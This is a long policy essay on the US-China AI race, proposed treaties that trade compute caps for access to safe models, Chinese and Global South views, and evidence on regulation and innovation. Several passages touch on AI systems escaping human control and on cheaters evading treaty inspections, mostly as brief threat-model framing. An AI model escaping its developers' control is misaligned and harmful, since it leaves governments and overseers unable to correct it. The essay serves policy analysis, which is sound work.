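The second assumption is that rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri says clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The effects of car emissions rules are weak evidence of what a licence to train AI models would do.

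The third is that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri tests this using three periods that Amodei set out in his 2023 Senate testimony.

In the near term, he worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. Deregulation removes the duties that would limit them, such as checks on where content came from and liability for harm. In the medium term, he expects AI to help modestly funded groups build biological weapons. Governments could reduce that danger by screening DNA orders and evaluating models. In the long term, he thinks countries racing towards *artificial general intelligence* (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) will deploy systems they cannot control.

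The argument is strongest for rules that protect the country that adopts them regardless of what its rivals do. For example, a laboratory that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whether the customer used an American or a Chinese model. Evaluating American models protects the country much less, because by Abiri's own account other countries will soon have the same capabilities. In the long-term case, American rules cannot stop a Chinese developer from losing control of its system.

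Abiri's title suggests that each country deregulates because the other does, to the harm of both. If so, a country that regulates alone may still lose out and needs an agreement with its rival. But Abiri also says that deregulation harms the country that chooses it, so that country should regulate without waiting for its rival. The DNA example supports this second claim, while the long-term danger looks more like a case for a treaty.

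*The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article carried by Homeland Security Newswire, goes further and calls the idea of a race that America must win at all costs "fundamentally flawed as a descriptive matter and normatively defective". It gives examples of people stretching the idea. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements made the same argument. Yet the ban would have overridden state rules that hardly affect frontier development. That is a good reason to distrust the slogan, but the rivalry can be real even if lobbyists exaggerate it.

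Anthropic accepts part of the descriptive criticism. Its May paper says the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good, and describes a continuing contest instead. The remaining dispute is over how much it matters to be ahead in that contest.

### What a lead is worth

Amodei claims that a country with the lead in AI could dominate others militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a better model is not enough to build and use them, because someone still has to find the minerals, run the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the war.

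Bauschard still thinks democracies must keep developing AI to defend themselves. He suggests that a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as carry out a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from.

Mythos nearly passes that test. Anthropic says that with access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those flaws to break into American systems. A lead of a few months was useful here because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the rival catches up. Abiri is therefore wrong, at least in cybersecurity, to treat a brief lead as hardly worth having. No one has yet demonstrated the much larger claim that a lead brings military domination.

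Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey the government that owns it. Both could be true at different levels of capability, but if the most advanced systems escape control, the country that builds them first will have no more power over them than its rivals do.

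## The case for common limits in exchange for access to safe AI

Amodei's plan calls for China to slow down and stay behind but offers it little in return. Some treaty proposals would instead give countries access to safe AI if they accept common limits.

### The treaty letter

The 2023 open letter for an international AI treaty contains the idea in its simplest form. Its signatories want to stop AI capabilities from growing unchecked while preserving the benefits, and they propose a treaty with four components. The first is a limit on the compute used to train any model, which would be lowered as algorithms become more efficient. The second is a "CERN for AI Safety", a joint laboratory named after the European particle physics centre, which would pool resources for safety research. The third is a commission to monitor countries' compliance. The fourth, "Safe APIs", would provide access to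 models whose capabilities stay within "estimated safe limits", to weaken the incentive to race.

The components depend on each other. Without the commission, no country could trust the others to respect the compute limit. Without the APIs, countries would give up future medical and economic benefits and get only safety in return. Someone also has to estimate the safe limits, which seems a natural job for the laboratory.

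The laboratory could also build the shared models. Tolga Bilge wrote a fuller draft treaty along these lines, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Under Bilge's draft, only a joint laboratory could develop models that need more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) to train, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. The letter leaves open whether the models behind the Safe APIs would come from such a laboratory or from, say, an American company. No single country would own the laboratory's models, whereas using an American company's models would make every other member depend on that company and on the government that regulates it.

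### What the offer has to outweigh

A government deciding whether to join can compare four quantities. Let G be what it expects to gain by racing, A the value of the access it gets by joining, R the value of knowing that its rivals have stopped too, and P what it loses by staying outside. Joining is worthwhile if

A + R + P > G.

A includes only what the country could not get without the treaty, and any country can already get a lot. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek charges $0.14 for its V4 Flash model to read a million tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. Governments can also download Chinese open models and run them at home. A treaty that offers models of about this quality therefore adds almost nothing to A. Its designers can offer something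 better, which raises both the capability ceiling and the danger, or raise P by making life outside the treaty worse.

Some countries would give up much more than others by accepting common limits. Brazil has little chance of building the world's best model, so it loses little by promising not to. The United States and China could each hope to win a military advantage that no shared model would give them. The offer of access is therefore most persuasive to the countries whose restraint matters least. The two leaders would have to join mainly because each thinks it is safer if both stop than if it tries to win.

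### Later and rival designs

The promise of access can easily weaken when someone drafts the bargain as law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. On sharing, countries would promise only to collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, which gives no country a right to use any particular system.

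The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024, named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. Because each government would regulate its own developers, a common limit on AI capabilities would depend on how closely they cooperate.

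Robert Trager and colleagues propose using trade to enforce common standards. Under their plan, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, an international AI organisation certifies countries whose rules for AI developers meet its standards. To keep its certificate, a country must also restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A government could therefore join mainly to protect its exports, even if it did not want to use anyone else's models.

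Scholefield and colleagues propose their own design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A developer could exceed a compute threshold under close oversight, with audits of its model, information security and risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Countries would give up less than under a fixed cap, because development would continue as long as the auditors were satisfied.

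The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, has published two much stricter designs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises the plan and puts the United States and China in charge. Both would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, potentially for decades.

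| Design | What members get | Who qualifies | Who sets the ceiling | What happens to violators | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty letter | Use of safe models through APIs | Left open | The treaty sets compute limits; nobody named for the shared models | A commission monitors compliance; penalties left open | Left open |
| Miotti | A promise to work on sharing benefits | Every country, as the benefits are to be global | The treaty at first, later an international agency | Members report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council | Nothing specified |
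| Certification, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues | Trade in AI products with certified countries | Countries that meet the standards and restrict trade with the uncertified | An international AI organisation | They presumably lose their certificate | Much of that trade |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | AI chips for permitted uses | Countries that accept the limits and inspections | A 15-member council, with an agency | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, in the last resort force | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
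| Scher and colleagues | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | The United States and China first, then others | A US-China council, with a technical body | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disruption of their projects | Chips and chipmaking equipment |

Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos would instead leave the details until later. They recommend a framework convention, which Scholefield and colleagues compare to the UN climate convention. Countries first agree on broad aims and then set specific obligations in later protocols, with market access and benefit sharing as economic incentives to take part. Such a convention is easier to sign, but relying on it is riskier because a country might accept inspections years before anyone settles what it gets in return.

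### Models, chips or money

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, treats access to models, profits, and resources such as chips as separate forms of benefit sharing. The difference matters to anyone who supports the letter for its Safe APIs, because MIRI's first draft does not include them. Under that draft, members may buy and run chips, but they "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees.

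Miotti's cap could even take away access that countries have now. It covers possessing and using systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download both models, but members would have to stop using them under the cap as written.

MIRI's designs leave existing models alone and restrict only new training. This preserves more of the benefits, but it treats a model as safe because of its training date. That is harder to accept now than it was in 2025, because Anthropic has since built Mythos and judged it too dangerous for general release. Scher and colleagues warn that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as its training. A treaty signed today might already need such controls, and a supervised API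 would be one way to provide them.

Chips are a risky reward because a country can use them to train forbidden models if it breaks the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this danger in a proposal called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. But the stock of compute would keep growing even if both sides complied, so a secret project could reach the level where development had paused faster each year.

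Suppose a cheater would need 12 months to catch up with the frontier at the start of the pause. If its hidden compute doubles every year, after three years it would need only a month and a half (12 ÷ 2³). These figures are invented, but if hidden compute keeps growing, inspectors would have to detect cheating faster as the pause went on. An agreement that rewards members with more chips makes this problem worse unless inspectors can track what the chips do. Access through an API lets members use a model without giving them the hardware to build a better one.

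### Moving the ceiling and punishing violators

AI capabilities would still grow under a fixed compute limit, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^22 within four years to block models of the same capability. Without a ban on research into better training methods, the limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers. MIRI would therefore ban that research as well, which is probably the hardest part of its plan for any government to accept.

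Whoever can change the common limit has great power over the other members. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the head of the new agency could change it immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Ten of the 15 council members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting decides, so six countries could be enough. Neither the United States nor China would have a veto, and it is hard to imagine either accepting this. The later design by Scher and colleagues avoids the problem by starting with a council of just those two, but every other country would then be subject to a limit it had no vote on.

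The designs also differ in how they treat outsiders. The benefits in Miotti's design are supposed to reach the whole world, so a country could wait for them without accepting any limits. In MIRI's first draft, only members may run large clusters of AI chips, and the agency would normally refuse sales to anyone else. Members could also sabotage or destroy the data centres of any country, member or not, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, though they would normally try sanctions first.

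MIRI's plan thus depends much more on P than on A. Countries would join to keep the computing they already have. But P is large only if both the United States and China belong, since a country cut off by one could otherwise turn to the other. An agreement between only those two would not last. Scher and colleagues think the next most advanced country in AI would probably catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced the limits worldwide.

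They also admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US-China talks on incidents could count as a very early stage, though neither government has presented them that way.

### China and permanent second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that the United States would refrain from slowing China's AI industry in exchange for China agreeing to pace its own development. Chip controls would presumably be one of the tools for throttling.

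This is a harder line than they took in 2025. After DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) called international collaboration the rational response. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that both countries back a single laboratory, the best in the world. Neither country would be behind the other, because both would have the best model, but America would have to share its most valuable technology with the country it most fears.

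A common ceiling on AI capability would also let China catch up with America, whereas an equal slowdown would leave an eight-month American lead intact. America would reach the ceiling first and have to stop there, and China would reach it eight months later if it kept up its speed. MIRI's plan has this effect, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks. American politicians are therefore more likely to reject a common ceiling than any other design, even though it best answers China's complaint.

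Safe APIs help with this problem only if the limit on shared models applies to everyone. If America offers China last year's models while its own companies keep improving theirs, China gets better services but stays behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which an American company builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two governments agree on a slowdown that China can verify, and China might also get the previous generation of models or a share of America's economic gains. Because the leader accepts most of the limits in this scenario, China benefits mainly from the American slowdown, and the older models are an extra.

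Trading knowledge for restraint has some theoretical support. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out a formal model in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. An early draft, *IAEA Solution* (2022), takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pact can hold without outside enforcement when both countries gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only for certain sizes of gap between the rivals. Intuitively, a country just behind the leader may prefer to try to win, while a leader that is far ahead may see no reason to share.

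Goldstein and Salib's threat would have to convince China that America will throttle China's AI industry if it refuses a deal and stop if it accepts. Recent events give China reason to doubt both. Trump backed down from his trade war last year after China retaliated effectively, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. This November, just before the Shenzhen summit, his administration did restrict China's remote access to advanced American chips. But Bessent had spent months pushing for action against China's pursuit of those chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), while other advisers and Trump's courtship of Xi slowed it down.

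The permanent chip ban proposed in Congress would keep the pressure on China but leave it nothing to gain by agreeing to common limits, because a president could not offer to lift the ban.

America may also need a bargain less than Goldstein and Salib suppose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that America could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead, because Chinese laboratories rely so much on following American ones. If that is right, the case for sharing access rests more on dangers American rules cannot prevent, such as a Chinese developer losing control of its own model.

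### What Brazil would give up and get

For a country like Brazil, the details matter more than the general promise of access. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is specific enough to examine closely, though its numbers are only its drafters' best guesses.

If a Brazilian company bought 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, they would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price in the draft, about $500,000 for 16. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed, the cluster would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 23 days. The ban would therefore restrict fairly modest companies as well as the largest ones.

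The company might instead adapt an existing open model to Brazilian Portuguese. The draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as "post-training" and sets a lower cap for it of 10^23 FLOP, which this cluster would reach in a little over two days. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, an amount the cluster would reach in less than six hours, Brazil would have to notify the agency and hand over the training code. The agency would have 30 days to respond and could extend that period. A special exemption for medical technology or self-driving cars would need two-thirds of the council's votes.

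Brazil would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days and accept continuous monitoring there. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours. The agency would decide which Brazilian research on more efficient AI models or chips to monitor and which to ban.

In return, Brazil could buy chips from other members with a presumption that the agency would approve the sale. That would help, since GZERO Media reports that the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to export chips to Brazil. But the draft does not oblige any member to sell, so the United States could apparently keep its own licence requirement. Brazil would have a vote in the conference of members and could compete for one of the ten elected council seats. It would also get some assurance that nobody else was building superintelligence,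 which is the main benefit if MIRI is right about the danger. But Brazil would get no right to use American or Chinese models, so a Brazilian hospital would still buy AI services on whatever terms a foreign company offered.

The greatest risk for Brazil comes after it joins. To leave, it must give a year's notice and either put its large clusters under the agency's control or make them permanently unusable. The more Brazil has invested in data centres, the more it loses by leaving, even if the council has lowered the limits or a supplier has raised its prices. This makes the agreement durable, but it might also make a cautious government hesitate to join. If the United States and China both belonged, Brazil would have little choice but to join, because it could not buy chips if it stayed out.

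Brazil would probably find the letter's bargain more attractive. It would accept similar compute limits but gain access to safe models, which matters more to a hospital than the right to buy chips. However, the letter does not specify the price of access, how long it lasts or who may cut it off, so Brazil could not yet tell whether the offer was good.

### Who decides that a model is safe

All these designs require someone to judge whether a model is safe enough to share or to build, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. The British AI safety institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a test's result, and testers cannot anticipate every way in which a model might cause harm.

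Test results are also hard to turn into decisions. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions, for example, is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. A cautious certifier would withhold many harmless models, which would make access less valuable, while a lenient one would eventually share a dangerous model.

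Miotti and his colleague Akash Wasil would place the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, the developer would show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet, so a regulator would have to rely on broader assessments of risk instead.

It is also unclear whose judgement other countries would accept. Scholefield and colleagues would leave this judgement to a network of national institutes. But the most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, which a government may allow only its own institute. The other institutes would then have to accept that institute's results. If an American model were offered to Brazil, an American institute would certify its safety, and the American government might want the model approved for commercial reasons or held back for strategic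 ones. China had no official national institute in early 2025, although several Chinese bodies did similar work.

An international laboratory could test the models itself, but companies would have to give it their most valuable secrets. It would also need authority to withdraw a model that proved dangerous after hospitals and government offices had come to rely on it. The letter's signatories do not say who would have that authority or what members would use in place of a withdrawn model.

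## How China and countries without frontier AI see controls and access

Most of these treaty designs come from American and European writers, who want limits and offer access in exchange. Chinese officials put access first. They describe AI as a means of development that every country should share, and they object when one country restricts another's supply of it.

### China's official position

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). A China Daily commentary (2025) says the plan prioritizes narrowing the digital divide, and ties this to countries' right to development. At the Shanghai conference that released the plan, Premier Li Qiang said AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He also complained about the shortage of AI chips, according to News Sniffer's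 *China calls for global AI cooperation*.

Xi Jinping went further in his keynote to the July 2026 conference, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), where he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and warned against "creating new historical injustice". The Business Times, in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, interprets the first remark as a rebuke of American policy, presumably the chip controls above all. But Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep improving their measures against loss of control. He accepts safety rules, provided that countries agree on them by consensus.

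His offers to developing countries were modest. China will provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, work with groups such as the African Union to set up centres for applying AI, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. If a hundred countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. A separate government plan released the same day promises better access to computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

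The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes its purpose as cooperation and governance that keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO is outside the United Nations, and its founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026). No member of the G7 or the EU signed in July. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

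WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, and its functions include common technical standards and support for open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. These objectives do not include limits on any model. WAICO therefore seems to share the benefits of AI without the usual condition that recipients accept limits on their own AI development, so joining it does not suggest that a country would accept a treaty restraining its developers.

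### How Chinese experts read the calls to slow down

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and American officials refused, the state-run *Global Times* asked three Chinese experts about the dispute. According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), they saw little difference between the two sides and thought both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance.

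Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thought that the rapid improvement of Chinese models had made American companies nervous about their lead, so they wanted their rivals to slow down. He predicted that no company would actually slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the talk of runaway AI gave companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, also a trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries will treat America as it would treat them, and that this way of thinking splits the world's AI supply chain. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said more vaguely that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance.

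None of the three experts works on AI safety, and a state newspaper chose them, so their comments are better evidence of how Beijing wants the proposal to look than of what Chinese AI researchers think. Ma's prediction also now looks wrong, since Anthropic has postponed training its next model. But the experts had grounds for describing the proposal as containment, because Amodei openly wants tighter chip controls and the largest possible lead over China. Beijing would struggle to tell a sincere safety proposal that includes those measures from an insincere one, and Amodei could hardly prove his sincerity to China while keeping them.

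Safety specialists sound different. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the report of an expert group convened for the China-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, led the group. The report criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking and calls for all countries to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also recommends joint monitoring of frontier models and an emergency mechanism for countries to suspend hazardous research or halt a dangerous deployment. So at least some Chinese experts consider wider access compatible with the power to stop a project.

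China's government may be harder to persuade. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Without some of that access, other countries would struggle to know whether a dangerous project had stopped.

### What Beijing is afraid of

In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) says American AI safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. According to Chan, China's leaders and the founders of its AI companies rarely describe AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They worry more about fake videos of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, children's safety, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. China's existing rules mostly address these dangers.

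Chan's main explanation is that American and Chinese companies disagree about how soon recursive self-improvement could push AI development beyond human control, a point often called *takeoff*. American companies fear it could happen soon. Chinese companies are working on the same techniques, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe takeoff is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. A government that doesn't expect a crisis soon has little reason to slow AI development, especially when its companies are trying to catch up.

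This complicates Amodei's plan. If takeoff seems remote to China partly because it is short of chips, tighter chip controls could make Beijing even less convinced that a slowdown is necessary. The controls might still make a Chinese takeoff less likely, but they would also reduce the chance of an agreement.

Cyberattacks and AI that acts outside human control seem to be changing minds in Beijing. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the head of China's main security agency warned that adversaries could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and he pointed to recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. On loss of control, Chinese state media widely covered the July attack on Hugging Face, and a senior official at the internet regulator later cited the American incidents in warning of "extreme loss of control". China could come to share some of the American fears without believing in an imminent takeoff.

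It is uncertain how far Xi Jinping shares concerns that AI could escape human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says his July speech contains his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. But "controllable", an old term in Chinese AI policy, can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests that Beijing takes the safety of general-purpose models more seriously because Chinese models are now close to the frontier. She leaves open whether Beijing is acting from conviction or seeking influence abroad.

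Chan would start talks by having each side acknowledge how the other sees the risks, and leave a global slowdown until later. That seems sensible, because a Chinese negotiator who expects takeoff far in the future and an American who expects it next year would disagree about almost any limit.

### Why access comes before limits

Most governments have no frontier developers, so they hardly face the choice between racing and slowing down. Their problem is getting the technology at all. The UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven countries took part in all of them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich countries, relative to income per head.

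In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Daniel Stauffacher (2026) of ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, argues that most countries will reject binding rules if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He therefore wants one agreement to cover both access and limits. His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. Many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise, so he says access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

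Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate fear, made more concrete by recent attacks. Stauffacher describes strikes in June 2026 on large data centres in the Gulf, which the attackers justified by saying the centres supported an enemy's military operations. The damage interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the war. A government that runs its health records on foreign cloud services could face similar disruption, even if its supplier kept every promise.

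Countries that switch from American to Chinese AI may become dependent on China instead. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She thinks WAICO could attract developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not help to write, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining traction.

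Stauffacher writes from Geneva and Chatham House from London, so the agreements governments sign are a useful check on these accounts. Joining WAICO fits the view that governments put access first, since membership places no known limits on their models. It does not show that they would refuse limits in exchange for something more valuable, because they were not asked to accept any.

### Using a model or being able to build one

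"Access" can mean using someone else's model or having the means to build one. A health ministry that wants an assistant in a local language could rent a foreign model through an API. It could start quickly, but the supplier would control the price and could withdraw the service. If the ministry adapted an open model and ran it domestically, nobody could switch that copy off, but it would need its own chips, electricity and engineers, and would have no guarantee of a newer version. Training its own model would cost by far the most, but it is the only option that would let the ministry control what the model learns from the start.

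Stauffacher favours adapting open models, which he thinks delivers most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. He also proposes shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities built with open weights, data and training methods. He is wary of every country trying to train frontier models, because a government that hopes to compete has less reason to accept outside safety limits.

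Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want an international mechanism for sharing algorithms, computing power and data, so that countries that are behind can leap forward instead of buying services indefinitely. They say the transfers must be "controllable and secure", but do not settle how a country could receive the means to build advanced AI without also receiving the means to build something dangerous.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij (2025) object to the language of the offer as well as its terms. They argue that "sharing" can describe a relationship of dependence, and that "benefits" hides the fact that companies extracted some of those profits from poorer countries in the first place. They compare AI with genetic resources. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research in rich ones, but despite several agreements they have usually not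 received the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. Wiaterek and Snoeij also fear that Washington could use benefit sharing to strengthen its dominance.

The criticism of the word matters less than the underlying question of who decides what to share. A country that receives a generous service but has no say in its terms gains something useful and remains dependent. But Stauffacher points out that donated hardware is no use without power, internet connections and engineers. For a country that lacks all of these, a right to build AI would be of little use for years, and a cheap, reliable service might help more people.

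### India and the United Nations

India has more bargaining power than most countries without a leading frontier developer. Before India hosted the 2026 AI summit, Wiaterek and Snoeij pointed out that it was OpenAI's second-largest market and the largest market open to the big technology companies. They thought India could use this to demand both frontier models and what it needs to develop such systems at home. Its IndiaAI Mission already provides public access to computing power. India has also signed Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. One consultant quoted by Fortune (2026) sees it as the counterpart to WAICO. Joining may help India get chips, but a deal on India's own terms would not necessarily help smaller countries.

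The UN gives those smaller countries a voice but little power to obtain anything. In Shanghai, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China promoted a resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. In a later report, the Secretary-General looked for ways to fund this through voluntary contributions, which donors are free to stop.

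Stauffacher wants the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance to negotiate safety obligations and access together. He would judge its access commitments by whether funded programmes follow. Chatham House doubts that the UN can deliver much, because it cannot overrule powerful governments and its search for consensus tends to produce weak texts. A deal that includes access would also need money and technology from the countries that least need the UN's approval.

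### When a ceiling looks like a ranking

Safety researchers see a capability ceiling as the point beyond which a model might help someone build a weapon or might escape human control, but officials in countries without frontier AI may focus on the fact that richer countries chose the ceiling while they were ahead. In the United Nations University essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns of a world in which some countries and companies control AI and the rest follow their rules.

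The suspicion is justified if the ceiling applies only to shared models. Suppose the leaders offer everyone a model one year behind their best, then keep it at that level while they improve their own. Five years later, everyone else is six years behind, even though the leaders have not broken a promise.

A ceiling that also binds the leaders does not rank countries in this sense, because no country may go above it. Stauffacher writes that safety rules should follow "what systems can do, not who built them". Under that principle, American, Chinese and open models with the same abilities would face the same obligations. This would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons.

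Applying the same rules to every country would still leave some at a disadvantage. The leaders would reach the ceiling first and could sell their models to everyone else, while a country without chips would have a right to catch up that it couldn't use in practice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would therefore give the leading developers more of the responsibility for managing frontier risks and base each country's obligations on its level of development.

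Stauffacher's binding rules would apply only to models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and proven to be exceptionally capable. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, but would need more than six years to reach 10^26. MIRI's limit would stop many ordinary national projects that Stauffacher's rules would allow. But a high threshold also lets more countries build powerful models without international oversight.

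Countries without frontier AI would also need to know that the leading countries were obeying the common ceiling. If China refuses to let outsiders examine its models and training, and America objects to foreign inspectors, those countries would have to take both governments' word for it.

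## Whether regulation reduces AI innovation

Supporters of a common ceiling would also have to answer the American complaint that such rules stifle innovation. The rest of the objection depends on that complaint, because a country's controls can help a rival overtake it only if they slow its innovation.

Economists have carefully tested whether regulation reduces innovation, but mostly by studying the EU's privacy law and French labour law. AI rules are probably too new for studies of the same quality. The results also depend on whether researchers measure innovation by investment deals, new apps or patents, none of which shows how capable an AI model is.

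### Venture investment after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to get informed consent to collect personal data, to protect the data, and to let people correct or erase it. A violation can cost a company up to 4 per cent of its global revenue.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied the GDPR's effect on young technology companies in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, partly by counting venture capital deals. They took the change in EU deals after the law took effect and subtracted the change in American deals over the same months. This design, known as difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both markets equally, such as a worldwide technology boom. EU companies had 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according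 to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was larger, about 31 per cent, for companies that depend heavily on data, as one would expect if the GDPR caused it.

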